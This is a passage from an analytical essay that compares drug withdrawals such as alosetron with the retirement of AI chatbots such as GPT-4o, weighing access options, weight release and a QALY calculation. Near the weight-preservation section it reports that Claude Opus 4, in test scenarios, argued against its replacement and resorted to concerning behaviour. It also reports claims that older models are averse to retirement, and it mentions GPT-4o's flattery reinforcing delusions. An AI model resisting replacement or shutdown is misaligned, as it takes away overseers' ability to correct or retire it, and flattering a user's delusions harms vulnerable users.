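The consumer group Public Citizen had asked the FDA to ban alosetron in August 2000, three months before Glaxo withdrew it. By the following April, the group was willing to compromise. Its *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)* proposed keeping the drug off the market but letting some former users receive it as an experimental treatment. They would need to have taken it without constipation, bleeding or severe pain, and to give written consent. A registry would record what happened to them. As precedents, Wolfe and Stolley cited the diabetes drug phenformin, which about 3,000 patients had continued to receive after its withdrawal, and the heartburn drug cisapride, which about 1,000 had continued to receive.

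This would have been a form of grandfathering, which lets existing users keep something that new users can't get. People who have already tolerated a drug may be less susceptible to its harms. But about 275,000 people had used alosetron, so the average user had filled fewer than two prescriptions, and tolerating a drug for two months is weak evidence that someone can take it safely for years. The proposal would also have excluded women who were just as ill but had never tried the drug.

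The FDA could not impose this plan because it needed Glaxo to supply the drug, and Glaxo declined to do so on an experimental basis.

In June 2002, the FDA announced that it would let alosetron back on the market. Public Citizen's *Don't Allow Alosetron (Lotronex) Back on the Market* objected that nobody would check doctors' qualifications or track patients. The group also complained that Glaxo, which profited from prescriptions, would run the safety programme.

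The harshest criticism of the FDA came from Richard Horton, the editor of The Lancet. In *Lotronex and the FDA* (2001), he accused the agency's drug centre of becoming "the servant of industry", because fees from drug companies by then paid for much of its work. He reported that FDA scientists who raised concerns felt intimidated and that officials excluded them from later discussions. He also claimed that Woodcock and Glaxo executives were privately negotiating the drug's return. Glaxo denied this, and the FDA would not discuss its meetings with companies.

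Horton's accusations about motives are hard to check, but he also objected on practical grounds to relying on warnings. The FDA had planned to tell women to stop taking alosetron if their abdominal pain increased. Its own scientists pointed out that abdominal pain is a main symptom of IBS, so neither patients nor doctors could be expected to recognise it as a sign of colitis. Early warning was "clearly not feasible", according to an internal memo.

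After the FDA's decision, Moynihan (2002), in *Alosetron*, asked in the British Medical Journal whether the episode was regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, or a victory for patients' rights. Senior members of the FDA's advisory committee warned him that more people would die.

### Use and harm after the return

Alosetron went back on sale in November 2002, but only about 9,365 patients had received it by early 2004, compared with 275,000 in the nine months it was on sale in 2000. The Pink Sheet's *GSK Lotronex* (2004) reported that in a typical month about 20% of the doctors who prescribed alosetron had not enrolled in the programme, and that only 36% of patients had completed a questionnaire about the drug's risks. The FDA had received eight reports of ischaemic colitis, five of severe complications of constipation and no reports of deaths.

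In *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, a statement to another FDA committee, Wolfe (2004) argued that the programme was failing. He calculated 0.85 reports of ischaemic colitis per 1,000 patients since the drug's return, compared with 0.31 in 2000. However, many of the new reports came from a patient survey that did not exist in 2000, and the later patients may also have taken the drug for longer.

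Comparing cases with time on the drug gives the opposite result. Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013), in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety*, counted 29 possible or probable cases of ischaemic colitis between November 2002 and the end of 2011, or 1.03 per 1,000 patient-years. If the estimate of 39,500 patient-years for 2000 is about right, the 84 earlier cases amount to 2.1 per 1,000, twice the later rate. But Tong and colleagues left out reports that did not meet the FDA's criteria, so the real difference is probably smaller.

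Their figures also imply only about 28,000 patient-years of use in nine years, less than in the first nine months of sales. The rate of ischaemic colitis stayed close to one case per 1,000 patient-years throughout. The programme therefore reduced harm mainly by reducing use, as predicted in the FDA's internal memo.

Complications may also have become less severe. Lacy and colleagues report no deaths among the confirmed cases after the drug's return and no surgery for complications of constipation. But with only 36 confirmed cases, this could be luck. Even if the complications had been as deadly as before, we would expect fewer than one death.

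Some patients who could have benefited probably went without the drug. Glaxo told the FDA in 2004 that its main concern was the low number of prescriptions. Lewis, a doctor paid to give talks for Prometheus, suggests that the programme made doctors worry about lawsuits. The FDA dropped the stickers and made the training voluntary in 2016, and ended the programme in 2023. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* explains that reports of harm had been stable since 2002, use was falling and patients now had alternatives. Public Citizen had wrongly predicted that the FDA would have to ban the drug again.

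### How much risk patients accept

The women at the 2002 hearing said they would accept alosetron's risks, but a few speakers can't represent everyone with IBS. In *Quantifying Women's Stated Benefit–Risk Trade-Off Preferences for IBS Treatment Outcomes* (2010), Johnson, Hauber and colleagues tried to measure what risks a broader group would accept. They recruited 589 American women from an online survey panel who said a doctor had diagnosed them with IBS and diarrhoea. Each woman chose between two imaginary medicines eight times. One might control pain better, for example, but carry a 1% chance of a perforated bowel that needed surgery. The researchers left out 13 women who always picked the medicine on the same side.

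They used the remaining answers to estimate a weight for each level of each symptom and risk, with the same kind of formula that predicts which of two chatbot answers a user will prefer. A medicine's total value is the sum of its weights. The maximum acceptable risk is the level that exactly cancels the benefit of milder symptoms. Suppose pain relief adds 1.2 to a medicine's value, while a 0.5% risk of perforation subtracts 0.9 and a 1% risk subtracts 1.4. The maximum acceptable risk is the point between 0.5% and 1% where the loss reaches 1.2, or about 0.8%.

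The table shows the average risks that the women would accept.

| Improvement in symptoms | Impacted bowel | Perforated bowel |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, all women | 1.53% | 0.86% |
| Greatest, all women | 2.65% | 1.34% |
| Greatest, women with more serious symptoms | 3.76% | 1.57% |
| Greatest, women with less serious symptoms | 1.64% | 1.19% |

These figures are well above the estimated risks of alosetron. Women with worse symptoms would accept more risk, which supports the FDA's decision to reserve the drug for severe cases. But the women in the survey never saw a risk above 1%, so most of the numbers in the table are extrapolations. The choices were also hypothetical, and Glaxo paid for the study.

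Johnson and colleagues did not ask about death, but a separate study described by Lacy and colleagues did. In that study, 186 IBS patients would accept a 1% risk of sudden death for a 99% chance of a cure, and those who had taken alosetron would accept 2.5%. Alosetron offers much less than a cure. Scaling the 1% down to match a one-in-eight chance of improvement gives about 0.13%, or one death in 800 users. Even the highest official count, seven deaths among 275,000 users, is about one in 39,000. Some deaths may have gone unreported, and improving is not the same as being cured, but the gap is very wide.

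Patients are sometimes willing to accept more risk than doctors and sometimes less, so a regulator can't assume that either group is always more cautious. In a survey about Crohn's disease, a serious bowel disease, patients would accept a 5.86% risk of infection over ten years for one level of improvement, while specialists would accept 3.14%. For a different improvement, patients would accept only a 1.52% risk of a dangerous brain infection, while specialists would accept 4.24%.

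People may also accept serious risks for convenience. In *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, patients would accept an extra 0.2% risk of cancer to take a pill instead of an intravenous drip. A regulator can therefore use the risk patients accept to judge how much they want something, but not whether others have a strong reason to provide it.

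An AI company could run a similar study with attached users, offering them a choice of hypothetical models that differed in warmth, memory and the risk of a psychotic episode. The company would learn more from their answers than from a petition. But it would need to know the real risk to use those answers, which would apply only to risks that users take for themselves.

### Three other disputed drugs

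Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system damages the brain and spinal cord. In its main trial, it cut relapses by about two-thirds. The FDA approved it in November 2004. The manufacturers suspended sales in February 2005 after two trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables people. Doctors then examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and estimated the risk of PML at roughly one in 1,000 over 18 months.

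At a hearing in March 2006, patients pleaded for natalizumab's return, and the FDA allowed it back on the market that June. The programme was much stricter than alosetron's. Every patient had to join a registry and could get the monthly infusions only at approved centres, where staff could ask about new symptoms each time. By early 2012, 212 of about 100,000 patients had developed PML, twice the rate estimated in 2006. But doctors could by then use a blood test and a patient's history to separate people with a risk below one in 10,000 from those with a risk of about one in 90.

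Devoted patients failed to stop the FDA from withdrawing its approval of bevacizumab (Avastin) for breast cancer. The agency had approved it for advanced breast cancer in February 2008, on condition that further trials confirmed its benefit. The drug delayed the cancer's growth by more than five months in the original trial, but by only one to three months in two later trials. None of the three trials found that it helped women live longer. It also caused severe high blood pressure, bleeding and, occasionally, holes in the stomach or bowel.

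At a hearing in June 2011, women told the FDA that bevacizumab was keeping them alive. Some may have been right, but nobody could identify which women did unusually well because of the drug, and women it hadn't helped were less likely to be there to testify. The FDA's advisers voted unanimously against the drug, and the agency revoked its approval for breast cancer that November. Bevacizumab remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer if someone would pay. Existing patients therefore lost less than they would have under a complete withdrawal.

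The most recent case is Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that mostly affects boys, gradually destroys their muscles and often kills them in their twenties or thirties. After a year in the main trial, treated boys did slightly better on a movement test than boys given a placebo, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The FDA nevertheless extended its approval in June 2024 to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

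In March and June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta, announced that two teenagers who could not walk had died of liver failure after treatment. It stopped supplying Elevidys to such patients. In July, after a man died in a trial of a related gene therapy, the FDA asked Sarepta to halt all shipments. The company refused at first, then agreed. Families protested that boys lose muscle every month they wait and can't get it back.

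A week after Sarepta agreed to the pause, the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could still walk. In November it removed its approval for everyone else and added its most serious type of warning. Patients take Elevidys only once, so a boy who had already received it couldn't stop taking it if something went wrong. He also lost nothing when shipments stopped, unlike a user of alosetron or GPT-4o.

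### What decided these cases

The table compares the four drugs at the time of the decisive ruling.

| Drug | Evidence of benefit | Could doctors identify who would benefit most? | Alternatives | Monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab | Strong | Partly | Less effective drugs | Strict | Returned with a registry |
| Alosetron | Modest | Partly, by severity | None for the women eligible | Weak | Returned for severe cases |
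| Bevacizumab | Weak | No | Other cancer drugs | Possible | Lost approval for breast cancer |
| Elevidys | Disputed | Partly, by age and ability to walk | Few, none a cure | Possible, but treatment is irreversible | Stayed for patients who can walk |

Patients campaigned passionately in all four cases, so passion alone can't explain the different results. The evidence that each drug worked explains more of the difference. Natalizumab had the strongest evidence of benefit and returned to the market despite a risk of fatal brain infection. Bevacizumab lost its approval mainly because later trials did not confirm its early promise, and the FDA did not need to show that the drug was more dangerous than the agency had first thought.

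Good average results may not justify giving a dangerous drug to everyone. If doctors can tell who will benefit, a regulator can keep the drug available to those people and spare others the risk. For alosetron, the severity of a woman's IBS was a rough guide. A woman with severe IBS has more to gain from relief, but she may not get it. Bevacizumab's supporters could point to individual women who had done well but could not predict which new patients would.

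A modest benefit matters more when patients lack alternatives, which helps explain why Elevidys remained available on evidence that might not have been enough for a milder disease. Monitoring matters most when doctors can act on what they find. Staff who spot the early signs of PML can stop natalizumab, which improves some patients' chances. A registry of alosetron users would have improved the statistics but might not have saved a woman whose colitis began without warning.

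Four cases can't establish a general rule, and politics influenced them. Glaxo had money and access to officials, and Congress was pressing the FDA over alosetron. Still, the same questions apply to an AI model, and for GPT-4o in January 2026 most answers were unfavourable. No trial had shown that it helped any group of people more than its replacement did. Nobody could predict who would do better with it, and users had many other chatbots, although some found none equivalent. Only monitoring looked promising. By the FDA's standards for drugs, GPT-4o would have resembled bevacizumab more than natalizumab.

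### Where the analogy breaks down

This comparison is fair only if companies should have to prove that a chatbot benefits its users, as they must for a drug. Drug law forbids companies to sell a medicine until they have shown that it works, because sick people can't easily judge this for themselves and a useless drug may keep them from a better one. Companies can sell novels and games without showing that they benefit anyone. If someone uses GPT-4o to write stories, her enjoyment is reason enough to want it. The comparison with drugs is much closer for someone who uses it instead of treatment for depression, and OpenAI sold the same product to both kinds of user.

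A chatbot also has no prescriber. The FDA could reserve alosetron for severe cases because a doctor had to prescribe it, and even then a fifth of prescribers ignored the enrolment rule. An AI company would have to rely on what users say about themselves or what it can infer from their conversations. As with abdominal pain in alosetron patients, users' distress would be a poor sign that the chatbot is harming them, since many people turn to a chatbot because they are distressed.

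Drug trials measure outcomes that doctors have agreed on, such as relapses or survival. People have not agreed on what a companion chatbot should achieve. Less loneliness, better relationships and fewer crises are all reasonable aims, but a model could help with one while hindering another. Without an agreed measure, each side can choose the outcome that supports its case.

The FDA also keeps a register of suspected side effects, which anyone can report to. It misses many cases, as alosetron shows, but enough of it is public for critics such as Public Citizen to check the agency's claims. No comparable register exists for psychological harm from chatbots. OpenAI knows exactly who used which model and for how long, while the FDA had to estimate drug use from prescriptions. OpenAI's records are therefore far better in some ways, but outsiders can't see them.

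Governments have some power to restrict AI models, but no outside regulator weighs a chatbot's benefits to its users against its harms and decides whether it may stay on sale. The company does this itself. Public Citizen objected when Glaxo ran a safety programme for its own drug, even though the FDA had approved the programme's rules and could tighten them. OpenAI wrote and applied its own rules.

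Alosetron, unlike a chatbot, could not persuade women that they needed it, and its side effects harmed only the women who took it. A patient's willingness to accept risk is therefore better evidence for keeping a drug than a user's willingness is for keeping a model.

Retiring an AI model is most like withdrawing a drug when the law leaves the decision to the company. The FDA can stop a company from selling a drug, but it generally can't make one continue. Glaxo could refuse to supply alosetron under restrictions, and manufacturers often drop drugs that sell too little, much as OpenAI retired GPT-4o when too few people used it. If a drug is life-supporting or treats a debilitating condition, US law requires the manufacturer to notify the FDA in advance, normally by six months. People who relied on GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 15 days' notice.

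## Forms of access between full availability and removal

A company has options between offering an old model to everyone and removing it completely. It can restrict access to some people or set conditions meant to reduce risk, much as the FDA did with alosetron. It can also retire the model but soften the loss for users, or stop running it and keep or publish its weights. The table compares ten options.

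| Option | Who keeps access | Risk it reduces | Main cost to the company | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid legacy menu | Subscribers | Harm to people who won't pay | Running and monitoring the model | Keeps the most attached users, shuts out poorer ones |
| Adults only | People who pass an age check | Harm to children | Checking ages | Leaves vulnerable adults exposed |
| Grandfathering | Earlier users | New attachments | Serving a shrinking group | Keeps people the model is already harming |
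| Switching sensitive conversations | Everyone, outside those conversations | Bad answers in a crisis | Building a good detector | Switches needlessly, misses cheerful delusions |
| API only | Developers and their customers | Casual use by vulnerable people | Running the model for few users | Strips away the app's safeguards |
| Access by application | Approved applicants | Use with no stated purpose | Reviewing applications | Applicants hide their reasons |
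| Longer notice with help | Everyone, for a while | Harm from sudden loss | Extra months of service | Extra months of harm |
| Successor with adjustable warmth | Nobody | The old model's worst answers | Development | Feels different, or brings the flattery back |
| Preserved weights | Nobody outside the company | All harm from use | Secure storage | Gives users nothing now |
| Released weights | Anyone with the hardware or a host | Dependence on the developer | Loss of control | Nobody can withdraw the model |

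### Choosing users by payment, age or history

For GPT-4o's last six months in ChatGPT, OpenAI let only paying users select it from the menu. Few of the people this shut out would have missed the model, and a company can charge enough to cover the cost of serving those who remain. Some users would accept a fee. The petition *Consider giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 Legacy Status* asks Anthropic to keep that model permanently, even if this requires a paid tier.

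A fee selects people by how much they want the model, and those who want it most may include those it harms most. Suppose 100,000 people use a model. Of these, 10,000 are strongly attached, including 1,000 at risk of serious harm. Among the other 90,000, only 900 are at risk. The company then introduces a fee, which 80% of the attached users and 5% of the others pay. The model now has 12,500 users, of whom 845 are at risk. The share at risk has risen from 1.9% to 6.8%, but the number at risk has fallen by more than half, and most of the attached users still have the model.

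A fee can therefore do some good, but the people who pay it need more protection than the average user did before. The company has a financial reason not to examine them closely, because its most dependent customers are the least likely to cancel.

An adults-only rule protects minors, whose consent counts least. Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in November 2025. Such a rule works only as well as its age check. If the company asks for identity documents, some adults will refuse to attach their names to intimate conversations. If it guesses people's ages from what they write, it will sometimes guess wrong. Even a perfect check would not protect vulnerable adults, and one of the early lawsuits against OpenAI concerns the death of a 48-year-old.

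Replika is the best-known case of grandfathering in a companion app. In March 2023, after users had grieved over the removal of erotic roleplay, its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that only users who had joined before 1 February could return to the earlier version. This gave the feature back to people who had lost it without encouraging the same attachment in newcomers.

AI developers treat business customers in a similar way. In early 2026, Anthropic closed deprecated models to new API customers but let existing customers keep using them until retirement. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. In May 2026 it shut out organisations that had never used the service, and in July it shut out those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. In January 2027 it will stop all remaining customers from training new models, although they can keep using their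 existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

A chatbot company could adopt the 60-day rule to drop casual users, but the rule would give someone trying to cut back a reason to keep using the model.

Grandfathering has the same selection problem as a fee. Joining early doesn't show that someone has used the model safely, and a user whose delusions began with GPT-4o would also qualify. Public Citizen's plan for alosetron dealt with this by excluding former patients who had shown warning signs. An AI company could suspend access for users whose conversations suggest mania or psychosis, after a clinician had reviewed the conversations. That would mean reading some very private exchanges, and users who knew about it might hide their symptoms to keep the model.

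### Switching sensitive conversations

A company can also restrict what people use a model for. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It began testing the system later that month. The Decoder noted that the safeguard was originally meant for moments of "acute distress", but that Nick Turley later described it as covering any sensitive or emotional topic.

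Users who had selected GPT-4o had to ask to find out whether another model had answered instead. They also couldn't turn this switching off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, which quotes a user calling the menu of models "basically UI theater".

These users had a fair complaint. They had chosen and paid for one model and were getting another, and offering them an explanation on request did not mean they had consented. OpenAI could have addressed much of this complaint by labelling every switched answer. Some answers later carried a label, but The Decoder found that people were still angry, partly because the triggers seemed so minor. Users reported switches after they vented about work, wrote harmless romantic language or described fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons.

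Any system that switches messages to another model when it detects acute distress will make many needless switches. Suppose one message in 1,000 shows acute distress, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about one switched message in twelve would come from someone in acute distress. Widening the trigger to all emotional topics would catch more people in trouble, but some people who use GPT-4o for company may then rarely get to talk to it, while those who use it to write marketing copy would be unaffected.

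Switching can also fail the people it should protect. In the forum thread *GPT 5 and 5 instant guardrails, censorships and re-routings*, a user who credited the chatbot with saving their life twice wrote that it now gave them the numbers of helplines they had already tried and found cold. Failing to switch may be more dangerous. A man who thinks he has discovered a new law of physics may be cheerful and talk mostly about physics, so a detector that looks for distress could leave him with the model that encourages him.

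Despite these faults, switching has one big advantage over a fee or a sign-up date because it responds to signs of risk rather than to how much someone wants the model. It works only if the second model handles these conversations better. GPT-5's low score on psychosis in August 2025 shows why a company has to check this first.

### The API and access by application

After 13 February 2026, people could still reach the 2024 versions of GPT-4o through the API or other companies' apps. This kept out people who would only have come across the model in a menu. But the most determined users may have ended up with the least protection. The switching system was part of ChatGPT, so people who moved to the API used GPT-4o without it unless their app's developer had added something similar.

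Running a model for a handful of API customers can leave expensive chips idle. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. In *On Deprecations*, written for their research group Anima Labs, Tessera and Janus (2025) propose something similar for Claude models. They point out that customers of Amazon's cloud service can pay in advance for dedicated machines, which start up from a stored copy of the model and need little attention from Anthropic. This deals well with the cost of idle chips, but not with the cost of monitoring for harm. It also suits companies better than individuals, few of whom could afford a dedicated machine.

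Claude Opus 3 is the clearest example of a model that stayed available after its retirement. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it in the Claude app for all paying subscribers and offered it on the API by request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it would grant requests liberally but was not committing to do the same for every later model. According to 量子位, paying subscribers could still use Opus 3 in October 2026.

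Anthropic has since retired Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Its *Model deprecations* page mentions no continued access to any of them, but it doesn't mention the continued access to Opus 3 either. Opus 3 was an easier case than GPT-4o. Anthropic chose to keep it available partly because users loved it, and considered it its best-aligned model at launch. The Opus 3 case shows that a company can keep a popular old model available, but it doesn't show that a company should do so when evidence links the model to deaths.

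Requiring people to apply for access lets a company ask what they want a model for, but causes some delay. *Economics of Claude 3 Inference*, an analysis of what it costs to serve these models on a small scale, accepts that Anthropic faces a real operational problem but reports that researchers doubted whether the added friction served any purpose.

The friction could be much worse for attached users. A lonely woman would have to tell a company that she wants her companion back, and she might prefer to invent a research project. A man who believes he and the model have made a scientific discovery would sincerely describe himself as a researcher. Reviewers could ask about applicants' mental health, but people who badly want the model would have a reason to lie.

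### Longer notice and a better successor

A company that has decided to retire a model can still give people time to prepare. Anthropic promises API customers at least 60 days' notice, and the last four notices on its list gave 60 to 62. App users may get much less. According to the petition *Stop Killing Claude*, they had only days' notice before Sonnet 4.5 left the Claude app on 15 May 2026, while developers could use the same model until 30 November. OpenAI also gave developers far more time than ChatGPT users. The shorter notice can therefore fall on people who are losing a companion, while developers get longer to solve a technical problem.

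In *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, Anthropic also suggests that people who are losing a model try newer models early, on the kinds of conversation that matter most to them, and let the new model search past chats. Users can ask it to study the conversations they most appreciated and write instructions for itself. Anthropic admits these methods can't fully reproduce a particular model.

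Giving users notice prolongs the harm if the old model is more dangerous than its replacement. In the earlier example, where retirement would prevent 80 cases of serious harm a year, each extra month of notice would allow about seven. The delay could be justified if a sudden loss does more damage, but nobody has measured how much damage notice prevents. A company could limit the harm by closing the model to new users on the day of the announcement. It could then lower everyone's daily message allowance in steps, so that people got used to the replacement while they could still go back to the old model.

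A developer might also make the replacement easier to like. OpenAI let users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of GPT-4o's successors, which should help people who mainly missed GPT-4o's tone. These settings can't do much for someone who thinks of the new model as a stranger.

If GPT-4o's appeal and its potential for harm came from the same source, as the Wall Street Journal's reporting suggested, a warmth setting that fully satisfied its devoted users would also restore some of the danger. A company should let people choose how friendly or talkative a model is, but not how readily it agrees with a delusion. It is unclear how far developers can separate these traits.

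People may also become attached to the successor. Another petition, *Preserve Legacy GPT Models*, asks for the weights of GPT-4o and its short-lived successor GPT-5.1.

### Preserving or deleting the weights

A company that isn't sure it should retire a model can keep the decision reversible by storing the model's weights. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* estimates that GPT-4o has 200 to 500 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 400 to 1,000 gigabytes, which ordinary cloud storage could hold for roughly $10 to $25 a month. Protecting the files from theft would cost more, but still very little compared with running the model.

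Deleting the weights would save almost nothing and would rule out every other option. It would also prevent plaintiffs from testing the model and researchers from finding out why it harmed people.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's promise to keep its model weights as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. However, users gain nothing from the promise until Anthropic lets them talk to a retired model again. The promise also lasts only as long as the company does, and it might matter most if the company fails. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its weights could pass to a buyer who saw no reason to keep them. A contract with an independent archive would reduce this risk.

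Tessera and Janus object that retirements are fully or partly irreversible. Even if a company keeps the weights, it can't give back the months users spent without the model, and some of them will have moved on. Its newer software may also no longer run the old model. The company can fix most of these problems at some expense, but it can't recover deleted weights.

Anthropic had reasons for its promise besides its users. It thinks models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which it calls the most speculative of its concerns. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to what Anthropic considers concerning behaviour when it had no other option. Anthropic now interviews models before it retires them. When Opus 3's answers included a wish to share its "musings", staff gave it a newsletter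 and posted its weekly essays unedited.

In an unfinished essay for Anima Labs, *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to retirement. Newer ones object less, which Starlight suspects is a sign that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic.

Such answers are weak evidence of what a model experiences, if it experiences anything. Developers train models on human writing, which often expresses fear of death, and Anthropic acknowledges that the interview setting can bias the replies. But keeping the weights costs little and puts no user at risk, so even a small chance that a model has interests is a reason to keep them, though a much weaker reason to keep running a model that may be harming people.

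### Releasing GPT-4o's weights

Campaigners who want OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights can point to several precedents. The petition *Open Source GPT-4o* cites two models that Elon Musk's xAI has released. OpenAI published open-weight models in August 2025 and described them in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) as its most capable. The petition also calls GPT-4o an assistive technology for neurodivergent users. A user who depends on it to organise her thoughts would benefit more from a copy that no company can take away than from a promise of advance notice.

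BlueBeba, the campaigner behind the October proposal, compares the finished weights to a cooked dish and the training methods to the recipe, which OpenAI could keep. BlueBeba also complains that OpenAI treats the model as too outdated to offer but too valuable to give away. OpenAI could answer that a model can be both. The weights would show competitors how OpenAI had built the model. They also differ from a cooked dish in that anyone could train them further.

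The strongest objection to releasing the weights is that OpenAI would permanently lose control of the model. It could not enforce safeguards, see what happened to the people who used the model, or correct a fault. *Microsoft, Nvidia urge US support for open AI models* describes a letter from a coalition of companies that support open models. The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but opposes "premature restrictions". OpenAI also signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

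In *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, Dellinger (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks open release risks making AI "ungovernable". Ball was responding to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model roughly as capable as the best public American models of early 2026, but said he might be comfortable with open weights at that level of risk. GPT-4o is far less capable than Kimi K3, so publishing its weights would give hackers or weapon-makers very little they don't already have.

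The danger specific to GPT-4o is its effect on vulnerable people. One of the campaigners' main arguments is that no other model offers the same companionship. If that is true, publishing the weights would also permanently restore whatever was uniquely harmful about the model. If existing open models can affect people in the same ways, the release would add little harm, but users would also need it less. The campaigners' best reply is that GPT-4o's valuable qualities are unique and its harmful ones are common. That may be true, since plenty of chatbots flatter people, but nobody has shown it.

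Before deciding, OpenAI could test this by letting outside researchers train GPT-4o and the best open models to be as flattering as possible, and compare how the models behave in long conversations with simulated users who are becoming delusional. If GPT-4o were no worse than the others, the safety case against release would be much weaker.

Publishing the model would also free fewer people from depending on a company than campaigners hope. If the petition's estimate of the model's size is right, running it at full precision would take 5 to 13 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Compressed versions would need less, but most people would still have to pay another company to run the model. That company could change the model or close, as Soulmate did, and it might have weaker safeguards than OpenAI.

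The choice of licence matters for the same reason. The February petition, *Save GPT-4o*, asks for a non-commercial licence, which would forbid companies to sell access and so exclude most of the people who miss the model. The Austrian-led coalition wants an Apache licence, which would reach far more of them but would also let anyone build a companion app on GPT-4o and market it to lonely people.

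Anima Labs has called for outside organisations to look after retired models without exposing the developers' trade secrets. For GPT-4o, an independent body could run the model for approved users, study what happens to them and shut it down if the results were bad. This would give attached users more than preserving the weights does. OpenAI could still publish the weights later if the evidence supported it, but it could never reverse a release. Waiting for that evidence would do the company little harm, but people who rely on GPT-4o would go without it in the meantime unless someone ran it for them.

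## One retirement decision worked through with numbers

Suppose a company is deciding whether to retire a model that 800,000 people still use. The inputs in the table are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates for GPT-4o.

| Invented input | Value |
|---|---|
| Remaining users | 800,000 |
| Attached users | 80,000 (10%) |
| Loss to each attached user if the model goes | 0.02 healthy years |
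| Excess severe harm | 1 case per 10,000 users a year |
| Cost of each severe harm | 20 healthy years |
| Horizon | One year |

If the company retires the model, the attached users lose 80,000 × 0.02 = 1,600 healthy years. If it keeps the model, 80 people who would have been safe with the replacement are seriously harmed, a loss of 80 × 20 = 1,600 healthy years. The two losses are equal, so a small change in any input can make one option better than the other.

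The example leaves out running costs and the longer menu, although the menu could matter under a plain sum.

### What a healthy year measures

Health economists use a unit called the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. According to POST, which briefs the UK Parliament on science, one QALY is one year in full health or two years at half of full health. The NHS's advisers prefer to score health with a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula turns the answers into a number that reflects how the public values each state of health.

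A loss of 0.02 healthy years is about a week of healthy life. A month of anxiety causes about the same loss, according to *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, which counts a year of anxiety in Dutch teenagers as a loss of 0.24 healthy years. The 20 years for a severe harm could be the average across equal numbers of deaths and psychotic illnesses, with 38 healthy years lost to each death and two to each illness.

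A common unit makes very different outcomes comparable. Dorsey, Thompson and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying the Risks and Benefits of Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*, estimated that two years on natalizumab gained the average patient 0.033 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) through fewer relapses and less disability, and lost 0.001 to the brain infection PML. Those estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion, but errors that large could change the conclusion for the company in the example.

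The unit is a poor measure of grief. *How Does Bereavement Affect the Health-Related Quality of Life of Household Members* (Pennington, Hernández Alava and Strong, 2024) used a British survey that included about 2,200 people who had lost someone in their household, usually a partner. Their health scores fell by an average of only 0.03 to 0.04 in the first year, with no effect beyond two years. The invented loss of 0.02 is at least half of that, which seems high for losing a chatbot.

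But the scores may miss most of what people lose. If five relatives each lose 0.04 healthy years, their grief adds only 0.2 to the total loss from a death, and few of us would accept that as a full measure of their grief. Pennington and colleagues also point out that an average hides people whose grief is unusually severe, and that an annual survey can miss the worst weeks.

Life satisfaction ratings cover relationships as well as health. The UK government's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) equates one QALY with a seven-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, lasting a year. If each attached user's rating fell by one point for six months, each would lose 0.5 ÷ 7, or about 0.07, healthy years, and the total loss would be 5,700 instead of 1,600. The conversion is rough because the figure of seven depends on a guess about how dissatisfied people are when life seems no better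 than death.

Both measures also depend on honest answers. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) warns that people who expect to be judged for grieving over an AI may play down their distress.

### Changing one input at a time

On a one-year horizon, the excess harm rate at which the two losses are equal is:

break-even rate = (share of users attached × loss to each) / cost of each severe harm

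With the invented inputs, this is 0.1 × 0.02 / 20, or 1 in 10,000. The table shows the losses in healthy years when one input changes at a time.

| Change | Loss from retiring | Loss from keeping | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 1,600 | Neither |
| Excess harm is 1 in 20,000 | 1,600 | 800 | Keep |
| Excess harm is 1 in 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 | Retire |
| 5% of users are attached | 800 | 1,600 | Retire |
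| 20% of users are attached | 3,200 | 1,600 | Keep |
| Cultivated attachment counts for half | 800 | 1,600 | Retire |
| Horizon is three years, and users adjust within the first | 1,600 | 4,800 | Retire |
| Abrupt removal severely harms 1 in 10,000 attached users | 1,760 | 1,600 | Keep |
| Life satisfaction replaces health scores | 5,700 | 1,600 | Keep |

The horizon matters so much because the loss from adjusting may be temporary, while the harm recurs every year. If half of the remaining users left each year, the harm over three years would be 1,600 + 800 + 400 = 2,800, still well above the loss from retiring. But if attached users never found a substitute and lost another 0.02 each year, the loss would grow along with the harm, and the two would be equal again.

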